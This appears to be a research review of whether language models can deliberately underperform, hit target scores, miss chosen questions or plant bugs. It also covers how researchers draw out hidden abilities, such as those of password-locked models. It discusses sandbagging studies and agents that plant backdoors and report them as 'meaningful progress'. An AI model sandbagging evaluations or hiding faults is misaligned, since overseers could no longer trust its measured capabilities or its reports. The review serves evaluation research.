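Without tools, language models are poor at choosing at random. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, using a separate request for each answer. When the stated probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" only 2% of the time. All eight models did roughly the same, almost always giving the more probable answer even when the difference was slight.

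The models can understand the task and still fail at it. In one test, a short genetic sequence matched two genes equally well, and the model had to assign it to one of them so that the overall results would reflect how active each gene was. All five models tested worked out that they should choose gene A 40% of the time, but then almost never chose it.

Models come closer to a target probability when they can see their earlier answers. When a model gave several answers in one response, the first was still the more probable option, but later answers compensated, and the average of ten answers came fairly close to the target. The answers were too regular to be random. At a stated probability of 15%, most of the models gave exactly one "1" in ten answers nearly every time. This regularity helps a model hit a target score, because the total varies less than it would with random answers.

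Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, found the same difference with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked 11 models for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 probability distributions. When they requested each number separately, 10 of the models failed the statistical test on all 15 distributions. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in one response, the median model passed on one distribution. Matching a distribution is a stricter test than hitting a target score, since the numbers must have the right spread as well as the right average. A model may also lose count, even when it can see its earlier answers. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models often write more or fewer values than the prompt requests.

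### Asking for a percentage

Gan and colleagues told two leading models to answer at a stated fraction of their ability on 250 four-option reasoning questions. The second column shows the score that a model that normally gets 97% right should get.

| Request | Score requested | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% of ability | 78% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
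| 60% | 58% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 39% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 29% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 19% | 1.2% | not tested |

Claude missed its targets by an average of 24 percentage points. Its scores were far too high for the first two requests and far too low for the others. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, stayed at about 90% even when asked for 40%.

The sudden drop between 60% and 40% looks like the pattern Yang and Zhang found. If a model is asked to get 60% of the questions right, a right answer is the more probable outcome on each question, while at 40% a wrong answer is more probable. A model that always produced the more probable outcome would therefore drop from its full score to almost nothing once the requested score fell below 50%. Gan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit perfectly, because Claude still got 22% right when asked for 40%.

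Ambiguous wording may also be part of the problem. Working at 60% of one's ability doesn't clearly mean getting 60% of the answers right, since a person could answer easy questions perfectly at 60% effort. But the models in *Failure to Mix* received an explicit probability and did no better.

The first systematic study of target scores had more success. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) reported that they could prompt or train both leading and smaller models of the time to reach particular scores on a test. Later training may have made models worse at this. Yang and Zhang suspect that reinforcement learning on problems with one correct answer discourages models from varying their answers. This is a guess, and the 2024 and 2026 studies also used different tests and prompts, which could explain the different results.

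### What a score below chance reveals

As the first section explained, a score far below what guessing would give shows that the model recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. But a model that knows none of the answers doesn't have to guess at random. It could answer D every time. Gan and colleagues show that any strategy that ignores the right answers has an expected score between the shares of the rarest and the most common correct letter. The rarest correct letter in their test was D, at 23.7%, so a model using such a strategy should average at least about 59 right answers out of 250.

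When asked for 40%, Gemini got only 32 right. Guessing would produce a score that low less than once in ten thousand tries. Claude got 56 right on the same request, a score that guessing could easily produce. But a score near or above chance doesn't show that a model lacks the answers, since a model that knows them all can deliberately miss only some.

When asked for 20%, Claude got 3 of the 250 questions right instead of about 48, apparently because it tried to miss every question. It normally gets 242 right. If it rejected its own best answer every time and picked one of the other three at random, it would miss all 242 of those and get about a third of the remaining 8 right, or roughly 3 in total.

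Smaller models seem to need a more explicit instruction before they score below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* tested three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters on questions with ten options, where chance is 10%. When the prompt told them to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker models, none scored significantly below chance in any of four subjects. When the prompt instead asked for the option least likely to be correct, two of the three scored far below chance. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, went from 54.6% to 2.4% in economics.

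The first result mainly shows that asking a model to do worse is different from asking it to avoid the right answer. The study treats the result as a failure to produce the expected sign of deliberate underperformance, but a much weaker model would score at chance or above, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly wouldn't fall below chance either.

### Lower scores that ignore the questions

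A model's average score can fall even if it isn't deliberately choosing wrong answers. A follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), tested the same three models on 2,000 questions with ten options each. When the models were told to underperform, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, while the other two models' scores fell by less than 3 points.

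Llama's drop came largely from a preference for certain letters. It chose E for 51% of the questions, and still chose E for 50% after Cacioli rotated the options so that E contained different text. With the rotated options, the instruction to do worse raised its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was E to 72%, nearly twice its normal accuracy. It was right on only 4% of the questions whose correct answer was A.

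Telling a model to play a weak student can also lower its average accuracy, but by an unpredictable amount. Gan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 stayed at 97.6% accuracy when told to answer at 40% accuracy, to imitate a weak model or to go with its first instinct. When told to answer as a beginner student, it fell to 32.0%, not far above guessing. The same instruction lowered Qwen3.5-4B only from 90.2% to 83.5%.

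In other studies, asking a model to play a student has hardly any effect. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 on reading comprehension questions. The prompt asked for the answers of a typical 10- to 11-year-old and added that the student might not always be right. Pupils in the comparison group averaged 69%, and the models averaged between 96% and 99%. Random guessing matched the spread of the pupils' scores more closely than any model did.

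The models' individual answers may be more reasonable than their total scores. If pupils get 69% right overall, a typical pupil is probably more likely to be right than wrong on most of the questions. A model that gives the most likely answer to each question separately will then be right nearly every time, even though a typical pupil wouldn't get a perfect score. Asking a model to score 60% has the same problem.

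### Ways to reach the target

Gan and colleagues came much closer to the target by changing the model itself. They trained a small add-on for Qwen3.5-4B on the answers of a weaker model, Qwen3-1.7B, and made the add-on's strength adjustable. They measured the model's score at several strengths on half the questions, picked the strengths that should give 80% and 60% of its normal score, and tested those strengths on the other half. The model scored 72.2% against a target of 71.1%, and 55.9% against a target of 53.3%. With about 245 questions, chance alone could produce misses of that size.

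The dial needs no memory because it applies nearly the same adjustment to every question. Gan and colleagues found that it mostly made the model more likely to answer D, so the model switched to D first on the questions where it was least sure. At the most extreme setting, 97% of the new errors were D, and the score fell to a low of 23.7%, the share of questions for which D was correct. Two Llama models trained in the same way shifted toward A instead.

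Like the geometry rule, the dial depends on the test. When Gan and colleagues applied the setting for 60% to two public benchmarks without recalibrating it, the scores were 17 and 11 points too high.

An earlier attempt by Gan and colleagues failed. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for scoring close to the requested score, but none of the three versions moved its score by more than about two points. To get the reward, the model had to give wrong answers to questions it could solve, and it apparently didn't do this often enough to learn from it.

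A model may also be able to create its own randomness. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompt that has the model write a random string, then choose its answer by applying a fixed rule to that string. With this prompt, capable models came close to the requested probabilities. The paper suggests using the method for games, varied writing and simulated human behaviour. A model aiming for a target score might use it to choose which questions to miss, but would also have to succeed in answering those questions wrongly.

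A chosen level of underperformance may be easier to hit on a long project than on a quiz. *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* (Ward, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on machine learning projects. Agents are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. The paper reports that they could lower their performance to specified levels. An agent keeps a record of its work and hands in one finished system, whose quality it can often measure beforehand. This probably makes a target much easier to hit than in a series of separate questions.

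Ward and colleagues also asked the agents to put particular faults, including backdoors, into machine learning systems, and describe the results as "meaningful progress". Wu and colleagues' figure of 73% for planted bugs in similar projects is a more concrete indication of how often such faults take effect.

The simplest solution is for the researcher to choose which questions the model should get wrong. In the example with 200 questions, the researcher could pick 60 that the model normally gets right, ask for a wrong answer to each, and ask for correct answers to the rest. This replaces one request for a rate with many requests for a single wrong answer, which strong models handle much better. Occasional failures have little effect on the score. If the model answered 3 of the 60 correctly by mistake, it would score 61.5% instead of 60%.

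In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) took this approach further to simulate students answering 377 algebra questions from the SAT, an American university admission test. They listed the facts and steps needed for each question and gave each simulated student a probability of knowing each one. A program then used random draws to decide whether the student answered correctly and, if not, which wrong option they chose. The language model only wrote an explanation to match that answer.

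The simulated students scored 85% if they were near-expert, 58% if average and 44% if struggling. An and colleagues also tried seven ways of prompting a model to answer the questions itself, most of which described the student. The model never scored below 86.5% with any of them, even for the struggling student. The comparison shows how much easier it is to reach a chosen score when something other than the model decides which answers should be wrong. It doesn't show a model underperforming, because the program made all the simulated students' mistakes.

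### Errors on the requested questions only

Missing only certain questions can be easier for a model than hitting a target percentage. A model asked to miss the questions on one topic can usually tell from each question whether to miss it, so it doesn't have to count its errors or choose them at random. But it also has to keep its score on all other questions unchanged.

In van der Weij and colleagues' experiment on dangerous knowledge, mentioned in the first section, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did badly on the dangerous questions while largely maintaining their performance on general ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise concludes that models can do worse on dangerous tasks when prompted to, without getting worse at harmless ones. The institute's own tests confirmed that even open-weight models several generations behind the best ones can underperform when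 prompted to.

The request becomes harder when the errors have to follow a student's particular weaknesses. The average score can't measure whether they do, as a control used by An and colleagues shows. For each simulated student, the control made almost the same number of errors as their program but placed them on random questions. A student weak on early course material scored 48.5% with the program and 47.5% with the control. But the student's error rate was 22 percentage points higher on the weakest skill than on the others with the program, and only 6 points higher with the control. For a student weak on later material, the difference was 8 points with the program and 0.1 points with the control.

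The dial also didn't reproduce the weaker model's pattern of errors. At the setting where Qwen3.5-4B scored about the same overall as the weaker model (75% against 73%), it still solved 41% of the hardest third of the questions, compared with 15% for the weaker model, and it missed more of the easy and medium ones. Van der Weij and colleagues also had only mediocre success in training a model to give the answers that a weaker one would.

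The results were better when the model had to call software tools, because those tasks have no answer letter to favour. On them, the dial reproduced the weaker model's mix of errors fairly closely, although Gan and colleagues could show this only for Qwen models.

Simulated students can also find the same questions difficult as real students do, but have a different average score. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) compared how often simulated and real students answered each mathematics question correctly, and found correlations between 0.40 and 0.78. Models that struggled to answer the questions themselves tended to match the real students better. But a correlation doesn't measure whether the overall level is right. It would be the same if the simulated students' success rate were 20 percentage points too high on every question.

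## When a model fails, is the ability missing or only not drawn out?

If a model plants a working bug, we know it can, but a failure shows only that it didn't do so with that particular request, examples and tools. On easy material, most failures of strong models do seem to happen because the request didn't draw out an ability the model has, but confirming this takes evidence beyond the failures themselves.

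*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, even one that nobody has found yet. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't effectively supply the ability. For translating French words, telling the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary is not. In the range example from the first section, describing the student's misunderstanding is reasonable, but telling the model to "write 17" only tests whether it can copy.

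By this definition, it is very hard to prove that an ability is absent, because nobody can try every reasonable prompt. Successes can also be misread. A model asked for a wrong answer to a true/false question may give one by guessing. One good bug in a hundred tries shows that the ability exists, but not that it is reliable.

### What would make a failure informative

The value of a failure depends on how often the method succeeds when the ability is there. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it. If the model has it, the method brings it out with probability s. If the model lacks it, the method never succeeds. After one failure, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

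(1 − s)/(2 − s)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and then it fails a test. If the test used a short prompt that draws out the ability half the time when the model has it, the chance falls only to 33%. If the test used a method that works 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%.

Several weak methods of drawing out an ability can add up to a strong one, but only if they fail for different reasons, and two wordings of the same request will often fail together. To show convincingly that a model can't plant a certain kind of flaw, researchers would therefore need to try varied prompts, worked examples, tools for running the work, retries with feedback, and training. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* counts both careful prompting and access to external tools as elicitation. None of the studies in the earlier sections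 tried all five methods on one task.

### Refusal

A refusal shows that a model is unwilling to produce flawed work, but the model may still be able to. In *FLAWS*, for example, the models that occasionally refused still produced errors for every paper. Refusals are usually easy to spot because they are explicit in the reply.

When a model fails to produce flawed work, it seems sensible to add a sentence stating a legitimate purpose, such as testing whether reviewers catch mistakes. It is unclear how much this helps, because there doesn't seem to be a published comparison of the same request with and without a stated purpose.

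Training a model not to refuse also doesn't help when the model already complies but does the task badly. In the auditing game described in the first section, Taylor and colleagues tried training the models not to refuse, but this did not raise the scores of those that the red team had trained to underperform, which weren't refusing to begin with.

### The pull towards the correct answer

A model can also accept the request, know the material and still give correct answers where it was asked for wrong ones. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests models on instructions that conflict with their usual habits. In one type of task, the model receives several easy questions and has to get exactly a stated number of them right. ByteDance's Doubao-1.6-Thinking had to answer only one of five correctly but got all five right, answering for example that the Earth revolves around the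 Sun, that 9 times 3 is 27 and that the capital of Japan is Tokyo.

There were 93 such tasks in English and 93 in Chinese. The table shows how often some of the models succeeded. "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before they answer.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 90.3% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 75.3% | 77.8% |
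| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 58.4% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 21.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 57.4% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 14.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.6% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 26.9% |

Missing knowledge can't explain most of these failures, since the questions are about as easy as naming the largest planet. Reasoning seems to help a lot, probably because the model can work out the right answer and decide to avoid it before answering. This fits the earlier finding that DeepSeek-V3.2 almost stopped offering correct answers as distractors once it could reason first. But reasoning isn't enough by itself, since GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model and still did badly in both languages.

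Zhang and colleagues blame the training data. The people who write example answers for models nearly always write correct ones, so the models learn to be correct even when the instruction says otherwise. This is plausible, but the study doesn't compare models before and after training on such examples. Yeltekin gives a similar explanation for why coding models revert to correct answers, but results from only one of the three pairs of models supported it.

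The same study also provides some evidence that the models have the ability. When Zhang and colleagues took 32 answers to each question and kept the best, four of five models scored close to 90% or higher on every type of task. They conclude that the models are capable of the tasks, which is probably right, but the method makes the models look better than they are. The judge that scored the answers was right about 98% of the time. If it wrongly passed 2% of failures, independently each time, a model that always failed would still pass at least once in 32 tries on about 48% of the questions.

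Models also correct mistakes when the prompt asks for neither accuracy nor errors. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 Wikipedia passages and replaced names, so that a passage might describe Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period. They asked eight models to summarise the passages, rephrase them or answer questions about them. They counted a name as restored if the output contained the original and not the replacement.

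Li and colleagues replaced the names in two ways. In one, a language model chose a plausible substitute of the same kind, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. In the other, a program added random noise to the numbers that represent the name inside a language model and picked the word closest to the result. The table shows how often summaries restored the original name. Most summaries left out most of the names, so the table also gives the rate among names that the summary mentioned in either form.

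| Model | Plausible substitutes: all names | Plausible substitutes: mentioned names | Noise: all names | Noise: mentioned names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3.5% | 14% | 7.7% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5% | 12% | 5.9% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 10% | 5.4% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.5% | 8% | 2.8% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 6% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.5% | 5% | 1.9% | 6% |

The plausible substitutes are the better comparison for planted flaws. The noise method turns every name into a single word, even a name with several words, so some altered passages probably looked garbled. Restoring a name in such a passage is more like fixing a typo than correcting a planted flaw.

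Larger models generally restored more names, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' greater knowledge, but the two Llama models differed little when the substitutes were plausible. Models may also have copied some names from the passage, if later mentions still had the original name. When Li and colleagues excluded names that occurred more than once, GPT-4o's restoration rate for plausible substitutes near the start of a passage fell from 4.4% to 1.7%.

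These models had no instruction to keep the errors. The prompt for the first task was just "Summarize the given text", and someone summarising a passage about an American Confucius might reasonably think a correction would help. When Li and colleagues added an instruction to use only the information in the text, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o restored about half as many of the noise-altered names. So clearer instructions weaken the tendency towards correct answers but don't remove it.

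The pull toward the right answer is probably strongest in long pieces of work. A short wrong answer needs only one departure from the facts, but a model writing a flawed solution has to keep to its mistake at every step, even though the rest of the problem still points to the right answer. This may be why Claude Opus 4.6 finished flawed solutions with the correct answer 70% of the time, and why simulated students drop their mistakes so quickly when a teacher objects.

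### Missing knowledge and edits that do nothing

Some failures reflect a missing ability. A model can't reliably avoid the right answer if it can't work out what that answer is, and it can't carry a student's mistake through a method it hasn't learned well. This could explain some of the failures on MalruleLib, the collection of mathematical misconceptions, where the models also got about a third of the problems wrong when asked for correct answers.

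An easy way to test whether a model fails because it lacks knowledge is to give it the correct answer. When Zengaffinen and colleagues tried this with distractors, it helped only a little, so missing knowledge was a minor problem there.

Models can do very well when the task is short and they have the correct work in front of them. For one dataset, Greenblatt and colleagues took 3,837 programming exercises that GPT-4 could solve and asked it to make its own solutions incorrect and explain why the new code was wrong. This produced 3,726 valid examples, or 97% of the exercises if each contributed one. Single attempts to plant bugs in larger projects and hardware designs succeeded only about half the time. GPT-4 is older than nearly all the models in those studies, so greater ability can't explain the difference. The exercises were easier, and they included only ones that GPT-4 could already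 solve.

In larger projects, a model may know what correct code looks like but fail to predict what an edit will do. Suppose the gradebook program sorts the marks from lowest to highest and then subtracts the smallest from the largest. A model could try to plant a bug by replacing "the smallest mark" with "the first mark". This looks like a mistake, but the program still gives the right result because the first mark in the sorted list is the smallest.

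Such edits are fairly common. About a quarter of the changes that Wu and colleagues first collected in machine learning projects had little or no effect.

A model can also miscount its own errors. In *Inverse IFEval*, Claude 4 Opus had to write three sentences with one, two and three typing mistakes respectively, but it put four in the last sentence. The model could misspell words and did so on request, but it got the number wrong.

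### Examples, retries and ordinary edits

A worked example can reveal much more ability than a plain prompt, even on ordinary tasks. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked models to find security flaws in short pieces of code. On the harder flaws, Qwen3-8B succeeded 8% of the time with a plain prompt and 28% when the prompt included one solved example. A stronger model, Qwen3.6-35B, went from 71% to 81%. The examples came from the same set of hard flaws, so they may also have hinted at what to look for.

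The effect of examples varies more when the request is for flawed work. *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed an example to underperform convincingly on machine learning experiments, while its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not. When models had to finish a student's flawed solution, worked examples helped gpt-oss-20b more than Claude Opus 4.6. Examples seem to help most when the model can't infer what the requester wants. They may help less when the model can infer this but keeps returning to the correct method.

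When a model can't predict the effect of an edit, testing the work and letting the model try again is a better remedy, because the test result shows the effect. This may be why retries worked so well in the OpenTitan hardware designs. Retrying without feedback helps less if the cause of the failure remains. Even with up to five tries per file, the small model that Chen and colleagues trained on reversed bug fixes produced no usable bug for 27% of the files.

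Another remedy is to describe the change as an ordinary edit. Chen and colleagues did this in a variant where one model planned the bug and another carried out the plan without being told its purpose. The yield was much higher than when the small model wrote the code itself. A model given only a routine request has no reason to refuse it, and may be less likely to reproduce the original code. But the two setups also differed in planning and in which model made the edit, so the comparison can't show how much the wording helped. A direct test would give one model the same edit twice, described once as an ordinary change and once as a bug.

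This remedy also leaves part of the task to a person, who has to choose the flaw first. Asking the model for a new feature and hoping that it breaks something avoids this problem, but Chen and colleagues note that this approach gives little control over whether a usable bug appears.

### Hiding an ability to see whether training finds it

Training is the strongest of these methods, but when it fails to draw out an ability, the result is informative only if we know how often training finds abilities that exist. When an ordinary model fails a task, nobody knows whether it has the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models, so they knew the abilities were there.

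Researchers trained a "password-locked" model to do its best when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. Its performance with the password shows that it still has the ability. The researchers then tried to draw out that ability without the password and compared the result with the model's score when given the password.

The main experiments covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining what is wrong with a piece of code. They had several results:

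- **A few good examples were usually enough.** For tasks with long answers, training on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because each answer contains so little information.
- **The recovery spread to other subjects.** Training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others. This often worked even when each area had its own password.
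- **Mediocre examples fell short.** Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B, took the locked models past Llama-7B's own level but not up to their full ability, however many examples they saw.
- **Rewards worked only if the model sometimes succeeded.** When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only reward correct answers, they recovered most of the programming ability. They did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced anything to reward.

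The last result resembles one from Gan and colleagues, who failed to train a model to hit a target score. The behaviour they wanted to reward was apparently also too rare. If this kind of training fails, that is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

A failure after training on good demonstrations is much stronger evidence that the ability is missing, but it has limits. The locks came from a small amount of extra training, which may be easier to undo than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model. In a simplified experiment with tiny models, Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock in from the start, and unlocking took two to four times as much data. None of the locked abilities involved planting flaws, so the results apply to that only by analogy.

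Later studies have supported the finding on demonstrations but made it harder to interpret. Taylor and colleagues found that prompting did not reliably recover hidden ability. The prompts they tried included unrelated text such as Bible verses, and some random prompts raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of underperforming ones. By contrast, training on one correct demonstration of a task restored the full ability of every underperforming model.

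But the same training also improved some models that weren't hiding anything. One harmless model gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions. An underperforming model gained about 35 points on computer security exercises, although the password raised its score by only 13. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and the demonstration contained a winning sequence of moves. An improvement after training therefore doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, since the training itself can teach it.

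Finke and colleagues built models that resist elicitation, because recovering an ability that is easy to elicit is a weak test of the method. In its private reasoning, their strongest model found the harder security flaws about as often as the original model did, but it left them out of its answers. Prompting methods recovered none of these flaws, light training recovered fewer than 10%, and heavier training eventually restored normal behaviour.

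A model's private reasoning can show that an ability is withheld rather than missing, since it may contain the solution even when the answer does not. If the reasoning doesn't contain the solution, the ability may still be there, because a model may be able to solve a problem without writing the solution down. The same check could help with planted flaws. If the reasoning describes a good bug but the final code is correct, the failure happened after the model came up with the bug.

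Training can also mislead. Finke and colleagues briefly trained the original model, which wasn't hiding any ability, on a weaker model's answers to unrelated questions. The share of hard flaws it found fell from 71% to 32%. A researcher who saw only the second figure might conclude that the model had never been very good at finding them. Anyone who uses training to show that an ability is absent should therefore give the same training to a model known to have the ability, to check that the training doesn't damage that ability.

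Researchers have also begun to look inside the model for hidden abilities. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) changes particular attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words. It reports that this reveals hidden abilities with little effect on normal accuracy. It still treats training on a few correct demonstrations as a strong baseline.

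### Drawn out or taught?

If training can teach an ability as well as reveal one, we need some way to tell the two apart. The model's performance before training doesn't help. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out, a hidden ability and an absent one can look identical until training starts. They propose measuring how much the model has to absorb from the training examples:

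excess description length = Σ (loss on each new example − final loss)

The loss measures, in bits, how badly the model predicts an answer before training on it. The final loss is the trained model's average loss on fresh examples, and the total adds up how far the loss is above that level on each training example. Suppose two models both start at 1 bit, which is the loss from guessing between two options, and both end at 0.1 bits after 100 examples. The first stays at 1 bit for five examples and then drops to 0.1, so its total is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100, so its total is about 45 bits. The first result looks more like drawing out an ability, and the second more like teaching one.

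The measure needs careful interpretation because a model may spend the first few examples learning the format of the answer. Donoway and colleagues develop the idea with mathematical proofs and toy models, not with requests for flawed work. But it would help explain results like the one from Ikram and colleagues, in which a very small Llama model learned to reach a student's wrong answer 70% of the time. We can't tell from that score whether training brought out an ability to follow flawed reasoning or taught the model the habits of the simulated students in that collection.

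There may be no sharp line between a missing ability and one that is not drawn out. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes four stages, in which training makes a common behaviour more consistent, makes a rare one common, helps a model find behaviour it could not reach before, or supplies entirely new information or tools. A model that plants a good bug once in 200 tries is at the second stage. It has the ability in one sense, but someone limited to three tries will probably not see it.

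### A five-part test

When a model fails to plant a flaw, it should be possible to narrow down the cause by testing the parts of the task separately. The following test is a proposal based on the evidence above, and nobody has validated it. With the gradebook program, a researcher would ask the model to:

1. **Solve the task.** Write a function that correctly calculates the range.
2. **Find a given flaw.** Read a version that reports the largest mark as the range, and identify the mistake.
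3. **Describe a suitable flaw.** Say in words what to change and what would go wrong, without changing anything. The researcher then makes the change by hand to check the prediction.
4. **Make a change as an ordinary edit.** Follow an instruction to return the largest mark, with no mention of a bug.
5. **Make the same change as a flaw.** Follow the same instruction, this time with the explanation that the result will be a planted bug.

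Parts 4 and 5 have to specify exactly the same change. If the model had to invent the bug in part 5, it could fail because it couldn't think of one rather than because the request used the word "bug".

| Solve | Find | Describe | Ordinary edit | Same edit as flaw | Most likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes | Yes | The model doesn't know the right answer | Supply a correct solution |
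| Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | It can't tell what faulty work does | Let it run the work |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | It can't think of a suitable flaw or predict its effect | Give an example, then allow retries with test results |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | It can't carry out the edit | Provide better editing tools or a smaller task |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it refuses | It is unwilling | State a legitimate purpose |
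| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it returns correct work | It is drawn to the correct answer | Let it reason first, or use the ordinary edit |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | It can do each part but not all of them together | Separate the planning from the editing |

Real results will be less tidy than this. Each part needs repeated tries, and small differences will mean little. If a model makes an ordinary edit in 18 of 20 tries but makes the same edit in only 9 of 20 when it is called a flaw, the label almost certainly matters. If the counts are 18 and 16, chance could easily explain the gap. A model can also have more than one problem. The asymmetry applies to each part as well, since a model may fail to describe a flaw only because the question was badly worded.

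Some published results fit parts of the table. Qwen3-coder:30b could answer nearly all the Python questions correctly but gave the misconception answer less than half the time, which looks like the pull towards correctness. Simulated students that explained a misconception well but dropped it after any feedback seem to show the same pull. DeepSeek-V3.2 could carry out most errors described to it but missed many of the experts' distractors, so any difficulty it had was in choosing the flaw.

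The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. The model may have identified the student's mistake and still corrected it, or it may never have identified the mistake. Asking it to describe the mistake before finishing the solution would help distinguish these explanations.

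## Does failure show that a model does not know its own work?

A failed attempt to plant a flaw is weak evidence that a model doesn't know its own work. Suppose a model puts a bug in the gradebook program and a fresh copy of it finds the bug at once. The first copy may not have known how obvious the bug was. But it may also have known and been unable to think of a subtler one, or it may never have considered who would be looking. Studies that ask models to estimate their chances of success are more informative. In most of them, the models are far too optimistic but still rank their chances somewhat better than guesswork would. Nobody seems to have published such a study on planted flaws.

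Saying that a model knows something about its work can simply mean that it answers accurately when asked in a suitable way. It need not imply that the model is conscious.

### Five kinds of knowledge

People use "self-knowledge" for at least five different things. With the gradebook program, they would be:

1. **Knowing the right answer.** The range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 27.
2. **Knowing whether its output is wrong.** The altered program will report 17, which is a mistake.
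3. **Predicting what a reader will notice.** A teacher who glances at the results will miss the bug, but a programmer who checks them by hand will catch it.
4. **Predicting which tasks it can do.** The model can write a working range function but would probably fail to build a whole school timetable.
5. **Knowing how a weaker version of itself would behave.** A smaller model would get the range right but the standard deviation wrong.

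A model can have some of these without the others, and different kinds of flawed work require different ones.

| Flawed work | What the model has to know | What could replace this knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Misconception answer | The right answer | An answer key |
| Working bug | Whether the altered program is wrong | A test |
| Error that a stated reader misses | Whether the work is wrong, and what the reader will notice | A trial with such readers |
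| Target score | How many questions it would normally get right | A marked practice test |
| Imitation of a weaker model or student | How the weaker one would behave | Records of real answers |

To write a misconception answer, a model needs the correct answer as well as the student's faulty rule, because it has to check that the rule produces an error. For example, a student who takes the largest mark as the range would still get the correct answer, 9, for the marks 0, 5 and 9.

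The requirement for a target score comes from Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They argue that a model has to predict which questions it can solve, and that an overconfident model will score too low. Strictly, a model that picks the questions to miss at random needs to know only its overall success rate. If its true accuracy is a, it expects b, and the target is t, it will deliberately miss a share 1 − t/b of the questions and score

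a × t/b

A model that normally gets 70% right but expects 90% would therefore score about 47% when aiming for 60%.

But overconfidence can't explain why Claude Opus 5 missed targets in the study by Gan and colleagues. The model normally got nearly every question right, so it could hardly have overestimated its accuracy.

### The argument from failure

The argument that failure shows a lack of self-knowledge can be set out like this:

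1. To plant a flaw that a stated reader will miss, a model has to know that the work is wrong and predict what the reader will notice.
2. A model that knows these things will succeed when somebody asks for such a flaw.
3. The model tried, and the stated reader caught the flaw.
4. So the model lacks at least part of this knowledge.

The argument is valid, but its second premise is often false. A model can know that a flaw is obvious without being able to think of a better one. Some wrong answers may be impossible to defend convincingly, as the specialists in *FindTheFlaws* found. The model may also refuse, or drift back to the correct answer, for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

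A model may also fail to use what it knows because nothing prompts it to check. Most models in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same kinds of errors when they came from an outside source. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text reduced this gap by 89% on average, without any training, so the models already had the knowledge to catch many of these errors. Similarly, a model asked to plant a bug might be able to tell that its edit has no effect but fail to check.

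The third premise can also fail, because the reader who catches the flaw may not be the one described in the request. In *FLAWS*, the request described a master's student who hadn't read the paper in depth. But a copy of the model that planted the errors filtered them, and it had been told that someone had broken a claim. An error could therefore meet the request exactly and still fail the filter.

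Finding an error after a warning is also easier than predicting whether someone else will find it. A warned reader has to find one problem, while predicting requires judging where another reader will look, how long they will look and what they already know. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13 papers with planted errors, in which GPT-4 struggled to find the flaws when asked for a general review but did better when asked specifically for errors.

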